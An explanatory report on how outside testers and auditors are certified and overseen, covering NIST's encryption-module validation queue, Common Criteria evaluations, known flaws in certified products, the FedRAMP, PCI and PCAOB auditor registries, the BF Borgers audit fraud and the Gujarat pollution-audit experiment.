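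A BlackBerry module that sec-certs first recorded in March 2026 reached the final checks in November, about eight months later. The security company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and six months later the authorities were still considering answers to their comments. From these few cases, a vendor might expect to wait between six months and a year after the laboratory has finished. More government reviewers would shorten this wait only partly, because 30% of the named modules were waiting for the laboratory to answer.

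NIST cleared some of the backlog by checking less. In June 2024 it began offering an interim certificate, valid for two years instead of five, for modules submitted before January 2024. NIST says the option has greatly sped up its work. The testing laboratory atsec says the reviews behind these certificates are less rigorous and provide less assurance. atsec knows the process well, but it also helped develop the automated system it would prefer NIST to use.

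### The retirement of FIPS 140-2

Long queues mattered more in 2026 because NIST planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after 21 September. It had started accepting submissions under the newer standard, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020 and had stopped accepting most new submissions under FIPS 140-2 by April 2022.

Historical status is milder than revocation. When NIST revokes a validation, agencies may no longer use the module. They may keep a historical module in existing systems if they judge the risk acceptable, but they can't rely on it for new ones. A module could lose its active status on 22 September without a laboratory finding any fault in it, and the change in status did not make it easier to attack.

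The change mattered mainly to buyers and to contractors who had to show auditors that their encryption was validated. In *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, Allison, an engineer at the Linux company CIQ, warned US defence contractors that historical certificates would weaken their evidence. CIQ sells Linux to such customers, so the warning served its interests, but one of its modules was also in the FIPS 140-3 queue on 24 November, waiting for a laboratory to answer comments.

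The number of products that lost active status in September is hard to determine because NIST's April figure of more than 1,000 active modules covers both standards, and many vendors had already validated a replacement. Vendors without a replacement could still support existing government customers but had nothing eligible to sell for new systems.

### Automating the review

NIST hopes software can do much of the checking that has slowed reviewers. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, attribute delays of up to two years to a shortage of staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. Their system deals with the last two problems.

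The laboratory first enters the module's type and capabilities on a NIST server. The server returns a list of the test items that apply, so a laboratory testing software, for example, doesn't have to explain why it skipped the tests of a metal casing. The laboratory uploads its evidence for each item in a fixed format, all at once or piece by piece, and the server immediately flags anything missing or malformed. The server also assembles the security policy, a public document with instructions for running the module in its validated form. Government reviewers see the submission only after these steps are complete.

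Algorithm testing already runs automatically, and NIST was building the new system into the live programme during 2026. atsec says the new system has become more urgent since NIST lost staff. Many modules were waiting for answers from laboratories in November, so earlier warnings about gaps could save a lot of time.

The server can check that evidence is present and correctly formatted, but not that the laboratory did the test well. Celi and colleagues intend to keep human reviewers, who would still have to notice, for example, that a laboratory has submitted a network switch as a software module. They covered only a module's first full submission and left other kinds for later, including those a vendor makes when it repairs a known security flaw.

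### The patch problem

A validation applies to the version the laboratory tested. A vendor that fixes a flaw in the module creates a different version, and NIST acknowledges that a patch may invalidate the validated configuration.

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw that lets attackers read keys from a validated module, and the vendor releases a fix four days later. A government agency that installs the fix runs software that no laboratory has tested, and under NIST's rule its data counts as unencrypted. If the agency keeps the old version, it complies with the rule, but attackers can use the published flaw to read its keys.

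Meanwhile the vendor has its laboratory test the changed parts and send NIST a shorter report. NIST charges $2,500 and puts the report in a separate, faster queue. Once NIST has accepted the repaired version, it may remove the flawed one from the certificate. An agency that followed the rule by waiting must then install the fix, after being exposed to the flaw for weeks or months.

The repaired version usually seems safer, because the old flaw is certain and a new mistake in the fix is only possible. But a small change to encryption software can do serious damage. In 2006 a developer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed two lines from its copy of OpenSSL to silence a warning from a debugging tool. The change removed nearly all the randomness used to make keys, and nobody noticed until 2008. A validation programme that approved every small change without review would have approved this one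 too.

Vendors can reduce the problem by keeping the module small. If the validated part contains only the encryption, they can patch the rest of the product freely. The maintainers of the Go programming language also let users choose which version of the module to build with. Version 1.0.0 joined NIST's list in May 2025 and, according to sec-certs, stayed there for 344 days. *Go and FIPS 140 October update* (2025), from Geomys, the company that maintains the module, explains that NIST clarified one of its testing rules during the wait and Geomys had to amend the module. After the module was certified, Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced a setting that always selects the latest certified version. By then the current release of Go already contained a newer module, version 1.26.0, which had just joined the list.

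Go users therefore have a clear choice between certified and uncertified modules, but the certified one will usually be older. For products that change more often than an encryption library, such as AI models, the version in use may always be newer than the version tested.

### Common Criteria

The CMVP covers only encryption. Other security products, including operating systems, firewalls and passport chips, can be evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international standard also published as ISO/IEC 15408. About 30 countries recognise these evaluations. The standard grew out of separate American, Canadian and European schemes in the 1990s.

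Requirements under the Common Criteria vary from product to product. The manufacturer first writes a security target, a document that identifies the product and version, the threats it should resist, the conditions it assumes and the security functions it claims to have. An evaluator then determines whether those claims are true. The claims may cover only part of the product, so if a firewall's security target leaves out remote administration, the evaluator does not have to test that feature.

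A protection profile limits this freedom. Governments, buyers or industry groups write one for a class of products, such as firewalls, and a manufacturer that claims conformity has to include everything in the profile. Buyers can then compare two firewalls certified against the same profile, because both manufacturers made at least the claims in the profile.

The manufacturer pays a laboratory that the national scheme has licensed. Evaluators read the design documents, repeat some of the manufacturer's tests, run their own and try to break into the product. A national certification body monitors the work, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. As in the CMVP, a government or a body acting for it usually makes the final decision.

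The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, determines how much evidence the evaluators examine. At EAL1 they mostly check that the functions work as described. At EAL4 they also study the detailed design and some of the source code. EAL7 requires a mathematical model of the design and a formal proof of some of its properties, which few manufacturers attempt. Evaluators also imitate attackers, who range from people with basic skills and equipment at the lower levels to well-resourced experts at the top.

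### Why EAL4 can be worse than EAL2

Suppose one firewall has a certificate at EAL4 and another at EAL2. The EAL4 firewall's manufacturer claimed only that it keeps a reliable log and makes administrators enter a password. The EAL2 firewall's manufacturer claimed those functions as well as traffic filtering and protected software updates. Evaluators studied the log and password check in far more depth on the EAL4 firewall, but nobody examined whether it blocks hostile traffic. The EAL2 certificate is therefore more useful to a buyer who wants to keep intruders out.

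A similar confusion surrounded Microsoft's Windows 2000, which received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. Microsoft had used a protection profile meant for well-managed organisations whose users aren't hostile. The profile required protection against casual or accidental attempts to get past the controls. The evaluators may have followed the standard fully. But as the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro argued at the time, the result had little bearing on a computer connected to the internet, where attacks are deliberate and come from outside the organisation.

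The higher levels are worth paying for when the claim covers what the buyer cares about. A bank card chip has a small, well-defined job, and thieves may be able to keep it indefinitely, so banks reasonably ask for evaluation against expert attackers. For large, frequently updated software, deep study of one version is expensive and soon out of date. The US scheme dropped general assurance levels for commercial products and now evaluates them against approved protection profiles, each with its own specified tests. This makes results easier to compare but gives evaluators less room to investigate suspected weaknesses that the tests don't cover.

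### Recognition and the EU scheme

Since 2014, countries in the Common Criteria arrangement have accepted one another's certificates only up to EAL2 or for profiles they have developed together. Governments evidently trust foreign evaluators more with routine checks than with deep ones. A smaller group of European countries recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, and higher for smart cards and a few similar devices.

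The European Union has replaced those national arrangements with a common scheme, EUCC, which began to apply on 27 February 2025. It keeps the Common Criteria's method but has two certificate levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how capable an attacker the evaluators imitated. Manufacturers can't certify their own products. Laboratories must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 and certification bodies to ISO/IEC 17065. For the "high" level, both also need authorisation from a national authority. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the certificates.

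EUCC partly addresses the patch problem by letting a manufacturer have its procedure for making and testing patches evaluated along with the product. The manufacturer can then release certain kinds of fix under that procedure without waiting for a full new evaluation. This makes the certificate depend partly on how the company works, as it did for makers of medical software. Manufacturers must also analyse vulnerabilities found after certification and report on their effects, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate if they don't deal with them.

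### Flaws in validated products

When someone reports a flaw in a validated module, NIST, its Canadian partner and the laboratory investigate. NIST and its partner can then revoke the validation, add a warning to the public entry or leave the entry unchanged, and they may tell NVLAP that the laboratory's work was inadequate. Many of the best-known flaws would not have counted against a laboratory because they were outside what it had agreed to test.

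Encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim had FIPS 140-2 validation at Level 2. In early 2010 the German security firm SySS showed that anyone could open them without the password. Software on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive an unlocking message that was the same for every password, so SySS wrote a small program that sent the message directly. The drive's encryption worked, and NIST initially believed the fault lay in the software that authorised decryption, which was outside the certified module.

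Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, let attackers read parts of a server's memory through a feature that kept connections open. The flaw was also outside the boundary of OpenSSL's validated module, so the module's certificate was unaffected, but the exposed memory could contain keys the module used.

Sometimes the standard is flawed. NIST once approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2007, cryptographers pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. After press reports in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had done so, NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Until then, a laboratory that checked the generator correctly would have passed it, because it met the standard.

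In 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found a flaw, which they called ROCA, in a software library that the chipmaker Infineon used in smart cards. Some of the affected products had FIPS 140-2 or Common Criteria certificates, including at EAL5 with additions. The library made RSA keys, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied together. To save time, it built each prime in the form

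p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes. M was nearly as large as p, so k was small, and a could take only a limited number of values. That left far fewer possible primes than there should have been, and the researchers could work out the primes of many common key sizes at an affordable cost. The keys encrypted and decrypted correctly, and their factors really were prime, so a test of whether the function worked would have found nothing. Someone had to ask how the library chose its primes. Estonia had issued about 750,000 affected identity cards and had to suspend their certificates.

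In the EUCLEAK attack of 2024, Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab measured the electromagnetic signals from an Infineon chip as it made digital signatures. One step in the calculation took slightly different amounts of time depending on a secret number, and he could use the difference to recover the signing key. The attack required opening the device and about €11,000 of equipment, which puts it out of reach of ordinary thieves but not of the expert attackers whom high-level evaluators are supposed to imitate. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Limits on scope don't explain this, since timing leaks were a familiar threat and evaluators of such chips look for them.

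The eighty evaluations probably weren't independent chances to catch the mistake. The products shared a library, and an evaluator who knows that a component has passed before has less reason to examine it closely again. The evaluators also used much the same methods, a problem similar to the shared bias in the phosphogypsum results. The affected products included YubiKey 5 security keys, which people use to log in to their accounts. Yubico had replaced the library in May 2024, but owners can't update the software on existing keys, so they had to decide whether to accept the risk or buy new ones.

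## Registries of auditors for cloud services, payment cards and company accounts

A buyer can look up an encryption module in NIST's database and see which version a laboratory tested. Investors and government agencies more often need to look up the auditor in an official register, because they rely on reports by auditors whom somebody else hired. The conclusions they can draw from a listing depend on what the register's keeper checked before adding the auditor, and on what the keeper does when the auditor's work is poor.

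### What a registry records

A hospital that receives a security report from a software supplier must identify the firm that wrote it before deciding whether to trust that firm. A good register gives each firm's legal name, its owners and a number that stays the same when the name changes. Otherwise, a firm removed from the register could return under a new name.

The entry should also include the firm's scope, its standing (good, suspended or removed) and the date its current approval expires. The hospital needs the status on the day the firm signed the report as well as today's, so the keeper has to preserve old entries.

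Registry keepers omit sanctions and complaints more often than any other fields. A complaint is only an allegation, and a rival can make one, so there is a case for publishing only complaints the keeper has upheld. But if a registry lists neither sanctions nor complaints, a hospital choosing an auditor can't use it to tell a firm with a clean record from one that has just finished its third suspension.

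Real registers contain less information than this. FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) sets the rules for the register of firms that assess cloud services for the US government. An assessor must publish a description of its business, its contact details and the services it offers. It may add positive customer attestations, but the rules don't ask for negative ones. The payment card industry's public list gives each assessor's place of business, contact, regions and languages. The PCI Security Standards Council, which keeps the list, warns in *Qualified Security Assessors* that the list may be out of date and advises clients to check it every time they hire an assessor.

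### What entry proves

Some registers record only that a firm has reported its existence. For example, most British organisations that handle personal data must pay a fee to the data protection regulator, which publishes the payers' names. An entry shows that the organisation paid, but not how well it protects the data.

Other registry operators check a firm's competence before listing it. They may examine its staff, read its past reports or require accreditation. Unlisted firms may still be free to offer the same service, in which case the list helps buyers choose but doesn't limit whom they can hire.

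A register can also confer permission to practise, so that a firm outside it cannot legally do the work. Permission often depends on passing a test of competence, as it does for doctors, but a law can require registration without requiring much of the applicant. An entry may therefore not show that a firm is competent, and the same question arises with California's registry of AI auditors.

The registries for cloud services, payment cards and company accounts all control who may do a particular kind of audit, but the organizations that run them differ greatly in how much they check before listing an auditor.

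### Assessors of cloud services for the US government

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, began in 2011 so that US agencies would not have to vet the same cloud service separately. A cloud company hires an assessor to examine its security, and agencies can then reuse the results. FedRAMP used to call these assessors third-party assessment organisations, or 3PAOs.

A firm that wants to become a FedRAMP assessor starts with A2LA, a US accreditation body. FedRAMP says the firm should expect to spend at least a year in A2LA's cybersecurity programme. A2LA assesses the staff's technical competence and checks the firm against the inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020 and extra requirements specific to FedRAMP. If A2LA recommends the firm, FedRAMP makes its own decision and, if it approves, lists the firm in its online Marketplace.

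To stay listed, an assessor must undergo a yearly review by A2LA and a full reassessment every two years, under rules published by FedRAMP (2026). It must report any change in foreign ownership within 48 hours, and it may not assess a service within two years of advising on it. A new rule also requires at least two completed assessments every two years, and is aimed at firms that are listed but don't carry out assessments.

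When A2LA finds a fault, the firm has 75 days to correct it. If it doesn't, FedRAMP marks the firm "In Remediation" in the Marketplace and requires a corrective action plan. FedRAMP can also require a plan because a firm's reports are poor, but the rules don't call for the public mark in that case. If A2LA's accreditation of a firm lapses, FedRAMP removes the firm as soon as A2LA notifies it. A firm can regain recognition after one revocation but not after two. Under the previous rules, a revoked firm had to comply with A2LA's standards for at least a year before it could seek recognition again, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Updates 3PAO Standards for Cloud Service Provider Assessments* (2023).

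These checks didn't make the reports reliably good. FedRAMP proposed changes to its assessor requirements partly because, it said, some reports still fell below its standards for documentation and accurate testing.

#### Microsoft's GCC High

GCC High is a set of Microsoft's cloud services for sensitive government data. Microsoft paid Coalfire, and then its replacement, Kratos, to assess the services. In 2020 both firms privately told FedRAMP that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft, according to a former FedRAMP reviewer interviewed by ProPublica. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share criticism privately if they were unwilling to put it in their official reports.

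Kratos rejects this account. It stands by its assessment and its recommendation of GCC High, denies that it would sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

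At a meeting in December 2023, Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor, Kratos. He later told ProPublica that FedRAMP chose the auditors, so it should take up any objections to their answers with them. He had a point, since agencies gain little from a list of assessors if FedRAMP repeats all their work. But FedRAMP had recognised Kratos as generally competent at assessing cloud services, and even a competent firm can't assess information it hasn't seen. FedRAMP's own reviewers had spent 480 hours on GCC High and still lacked diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted the data.

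FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it, and attached a report with a warning about unknown risks. In the preceding years, an agency that checked only the Marketplace would have seen the service listed as "in process" with a recognised assessor. If the former reviewer is right, FedRAMP knew about the assessor's doubts but almost nobody else did.

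#### The 2026 redesign

FedRAMP has since changed what it asks of assessors. Its Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched in June, opened a new certification route called FedRAMP 20x to all cloud companies after a pilot. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) describes the evidence under this route as clearer, more measurable and more reusable. According to FedRAMP, the older route, Rev5, will accept no new certifications after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) says that four certification classes, A to D, have replaced the old low, moderate and high impact levels. Class A is for companies working towards a higher class.

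According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, assessors no longer make an overall recommendation or write a separate assessment report when FedRAMP itself handles the certification. For every rule, they verify that the company's documents meet the requirement and validate that the service works as documented. Their findings go into a record that the cloud company maintains, and FedRAMP expects them to explain any concerns during its own assessment. FedRAMP also tells them not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning unwritten requirements. An agency that sponsors a certification by the older route can still ask for a traditional report and recommendation.

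The name also changed to "independent assessment service". FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* attributes this change to the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which made FedRAMP responsible for assessing services and merely allowed it to use outside assessors.

Moving the overall judgement from the assessor to FedRAMP solves part of the problem with GCC High, because an assessor no longer has to recommend for or against its own client. But FedRAMP now needs staff who can make that judgement. ProPublica counted roughly two dozen remaining employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. The agency that houses FedRAMP told ProPublica that the programme's job is to give agencies enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. That leaves the decision with agencies, which often lack the staff for a thorough review.

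### Assessors of payment card security

Shops and payment processors that handle card data must follow a security standard called PCI DSS. The card companies set up the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. The Council also qualifies the firms that check compliance on site, known as Qualified Security Assessors (QSAs). Its power to do this comes from contracts between the card companies, banks and merchants, and from an agreement that each assessor signs with the Council, rather than from statute.

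The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) sets out how a firm joins the list. The firm must show that it is a legitimate, insured and independent business with a system for reviewing its own work. Each employee who will lead assessments must hold at least two recognised professional certifications and complete the Council's training. The Council lists firms and makes individual assessors searchable, so a shop can check both. Firms qualify for particular regions, and both firms and assessors must requalify every year.

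The Council mainly checks firms after admitting them. It can audit a firm at any time by asking for past compliance reports, with the clients' details blacked out, and the working papers behind them. If an assessor reported that a supermarket chain changes the default passwords on its tills, the Council's reviewers could look for a record of which tills the assessor examined and what it found. They would have more trouble telling whether the assessor had picked the right tills. PCI Security Standards Council's *Updates Made to Qualified Security Assessor Program* (2023) describes a June 2023 revision that suggested as best practice, but didn't require, that firms write down how they choose samples.

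#### Red text

If a firm's work falls short, the Council may offer it remediation, in which the firm signs an agreement, pays a fee and follows an improvement plan. During remediation, the firm can normally keep assessing clients, but the public list shows its details in red with the words "In Remediation". Once the Council is satisfied, the entry returns to black text and "In Good Standing". If the firm refuses remediation or fails to complete it, the Council can revoke its status.

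A shop about to hire the firm can see the red text and ask what went wrong, but the text is hard to interpret. Digital Transactions quotes the Council's explanation that a firm may enter remediation because a series of its reports lacked documentation or because it didn't renew its insurance. Missing documentation should worry a client far more than lapsed insurance. The Council doesn't say which reason applies and refers anyone who asks to the firm.

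When the PCI Security Standards Council revokes a firm's qualification, it removes the firm from its list and may notify others. The firm has 30 days to appeal by post. It can usually reapply after 180 days, but must wait two years if it lost its qualification for poor quality or for refusing remediation. According to the Council's *Can PCI SSC revoke a QSA Company's eligibility to participate*, a firm can also lose the right to use trainee assessors for at least a year while keeping its main qualification.

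In August 2011 the Council revoked the status of an assessor called CSO after requiring it to correct its practices. Dark Reading's *PCI QSA Status Revocation a Shot Across the Bow for QSAs* discussed whether the case was a one-off or a warning to other assessors. The quality programme was three years old by then. SC Magazine's *PCI Council revokes company's QSA status* reported that several firms had already gone through remediation and a number had left voluntarily. Firms that leave voluntarily disappear from the list just as firms that close down do, so the number of revocations probably understates how many weak assessors the programme has removed.

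### Auditors of public companies

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, auditors had mostly regulated themselves. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Some proposals for overseeing AI auditors are modeled on it.

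#### Registration

An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it may audit a company listed in the United States. In its application, the firm lists the public companies it audits, the fees they pay, and its accountants and their licence numbers. It must also describe its quality controls and disclose any criminal or disciplinary proceedings. The Board normally has 45 days to decide. Once registered, the firm must file a report every year and promptly disclose certain events, such as new proceedings against it.

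The PCAOB can refuse an applicant, but its staff don't watch the firm carry out an audit before registering it. Registration is therefore strong as permission but weak as proof of competence, almost the reverse of accreditation at A2LA, whose assessors focus on competence. A firm can also register without auditing any public companies, which leaves the PCAOB with no such audits to inspect.

#### Inspection

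The PCAOB examines a firm's work only after the firm has begun auditing. Each year it inspects firms with more than 100 public company clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most audits by risk and some at random, then read the working papers.

The most serious kind of finding, called a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. For example, it might have tested a company's sales against a spreadsheet from the company's own staff without checking that the spreadsheet was complete. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that such a finding doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong.

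Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed across all firms in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Ho and Flook (2026) report the rates for the six largest firms in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
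|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four accounting firms audit about 80% of the US stock market by value. Their combined deficiency rate in inspections fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Inspectors found fault with a much higher share of brokerage audits, 66% of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

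#### Whether the Big Four improved that much

*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that the fall is implausibly steep. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been about 17%. The article estimates the odds of the overall drop occurring by chance alone at 1 in 14,000.

That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether the audits improved, the inspectors became more lenient, or the selection of audits changed. The article's author suspects leniency, partly because of the dates on the reports. A year earlier, all four reports carried the same date in February. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May 2026, PricewaterhouseCoopers' 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July. A firm can object to a draft, and the Board can then change it, all in secret. The author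 thinks such objections may have led the Board to remove some findings, but admits that this is speculation.

Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates have also been low before, which makes the 2025 figures a little less surprising. In 2020, the Big Four's combined rate was 12%, and Deloitte's was 4%. Outsiders have no good way to settle the matter because the law keeps the draft reports confidential, but the companies' audit committees can ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final reports.

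#### Discipline

The PCAOB can fine a firm, restrict its work, or suspend or revoke its registration. It can also bar individual accountants. Its hearings are normally private, and an appeal to the SEC puts the sanction on hold. The PCAOB can't enforce or announce the sanction until the SEC lifts that stay or decides the case. A firm can therefore go on signing audits for years while its clients' investors know nothing about the case.

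The Board's enforcement slowed in 2025, when it brought 37 disciplinary actions and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

#### The Board's legal position

In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the PCAOB's existence but struck down the rule that its members could be removed only for good cause. The SEC can now dismiss them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the members. Canadian Accountant reports a 9% budget cut, a staff cut of about 5%, and a new council to advise on changing inspections.

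The PCAOB keeps its powers under the 2002 law, and firms must still register with it to audit public companies. How aggressively it uses those powers depends heavily on who runs the SEC. Some accountants have sued to stop the PCAOB's private disciplinary hearings, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that people facing SEC fines for fraud are entitled to a jury.

### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a registered accounting firm in Colorado run by Benjamin Borgers, had hundreds of public company clients. Most were small, and the best known was Trump Media & Technology Group, the owner of Truth Social. On 3 May 2024 the SEC charged the firm and Borgers with fraud on a scale it had rarely seen in an auditor.

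According to the SEC's order, the firm's work between January 2021 and June 2023 went into more than 1,500 filings by 369 clients, and it didn't meet PCAOB standards in at least three quarters of those filings. On Borgers' instructions, staff took the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that had never taken place, and stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had approved the work. A firm isn't allowed to issue its report without that second review, because a partner outside the audit team may catch what the team has missed. More than 500 of the filings contained an audit report in which the firm falsely stated that it had followed PCAOB standards.

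Borgers and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC immediately and permanently barred both from auditing public companies. Hundreds of companies had to find new auditors at once. They could no longer use the firm's audits in new annual reports, so any company that needed to include the previous year's figures had to pay to have that year audited again. Investors had relied on checks that nobody had made, though the order doesn't establish that the clients' accounts were false.

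Everyone involved could have looked the firm up and found it properly registered, because it had filed the right forms and registration doesn't involve watching an audit. Inspection came closer to catching the problem. Press reports at the time said PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in every audit they reviewed at the firm in a recent inspection. But an inspection report is mainly meant to make a firm improve, and even the worst result doesn't suspend its registration, so the firm could keep taking on clients.

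The registry's own data contained clues. For each public company audit, the audit firm must file a publicly searchable form with the PCAOB naming the partner in charge. More than 500 audit reports in 30 months comes to about 17 a month, far more than one partner could supervise properly. A search by name might have missed some of them, because Borgers' name was spelled 14 different ways on the forms, according to the *Financial Times*. But firms must also give each partner a permanent identification number and enter it on every form, so a count by number should have avoided that problem. An automatic warning when the count passed some limit would have cost little. It would have given inspectors a reason to visit sooner and ask who was doing the work, though it wouldn't have proved fraud.

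### Removing an assessor, and finding out about past failures

| | FedRAMP | Payment cards | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove an assessor | FedRAMP, or in effect A2LA by ending its accreditation | The PCI Council | The PCAOB; the SEC can also bar a firm |
| How fast | Immediately if accreditation lapses; 75 days for corrections, then a plan with no fixed end | Immediately if the firm no longer meets requirements; remediation has no fixed end | After a disciplinary case, with sanctions on hold during an appeal |
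| What a user can see | Current status, including some remediation | Current status, including remediation | Inspection reports for past years, and final sanctions |

The PCI Council can act fastest, because a contract lets it remove a firm from its list as soon as the firm stops meeting the requirements. The process is less fair, however, since the Council writes the rules, judges whether a firm has broken them and hears the appeal. Accountants facing PCAOB discipline get a hearing and a review by the SEC, which protects honest firms from inspectors' mistakes but also delays action against dishonest ones.

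In practice, none of the three registry keepers seems eager to remove anyone. FedRAMP and the Council both prefer to make a weak firm improve, which is often sensible because removal would force clients in the middle of an assessment to start again. But a client that hires a firm during remediation may get the same poor work that led to the remediation. Since 2023, FedRAMP's rules have at least required that the cloud companies and agency concerned be notified when it is reviewing an assessor's performance.

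The PCAOB's register is the most useful for learning about a firm's past failures. Anyone can read its inspection reports from earlier years or download the data. The PCAOB (2026) also publishes criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm hasn't fixed them within 12 months. The payment card list doesn't distinguish firms that have completed remediation from firms that never needed it.

Even the PCAOB's reports don't name the companies whose audits inspectors found deficient. An investor can learn that inspectors faulted 10 of the 29 BDO audits they reviewed in 2025, but not whether any of the 10 was of a company she owns shares in.

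## Who pays the tester, and who checks the tester's work

In most outside testing, the company being tested chooses and pays the tester. Microsoft chose and paid the firms that assessed GCC High, BF Borgers' clients did the same with BF Borgers, and the vendor of an encryption module hires the laboratory that tests it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

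The SEC charged BF Borgers with fraud, but a tester can favour its client without writing anything false.

### Leniency without fraud

Suppose a bottling company pays a laboratory to check its water against a limit of 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and the laboratory hopes to keep the contract. One sample reads 10.3. The analyst suspects a mistake, runs the sample again, gets 9.8 and reports that. If the first reading had been 9.8, she wouldn't have thought to repeat the test. When the true lead content is exactly at the limit, a single reading has an even chance of passing. Repeating only the failed tests, once each, raises the chance to 75%, even though every reading is genuine.

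An assessor who traced that job through the laboratory's records could find both readings. Auditors leave less of a trail because so much of their work is judgement. An auditor who wants to keep a client may call a weakness "minor", or accept a manager's explanation instead of asking for ten more records, and she may believe she is being reasonable.

Reports can also become more lenient even if no tester changes its behaviour. Suppose five honest laboratories differ a little in strictness. A company that can choose among them will learn which one passes the most products and hire it. The stricter laboratories lose work, and the average report becomes more favourable.

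Some testers also depend on the client for access. The water laboratory could buy a bottle in a shop and test it, but an evaluator can't test an AI model before its release unless the developer provides access. Even an evaluator who takes no fee could lose that access by annoying the developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on these pressures comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator. The state's High Court had required yearly audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

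On paper, Gujarat had in effect a registry of qualified auditors, with rules for entry, rotation and removal. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed their certification every two years. Each team had four members with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

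But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants outside the reform reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors went well beyond leniency and often skipped some of the required measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant no longer controlled the fee. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, often within two weeks.

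In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched these repeat measurements, called backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

#### Effects on reports and pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been warned. The difference was large for suspended particles from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

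| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | In auditors' reports | In backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but 59% of backcheck readings were above it. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just below the limit, perhaps because very low ones would have attracted attention.

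Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut that share by about 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Auditors in the reformed system still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the backchecks found, so some false reporting continued.

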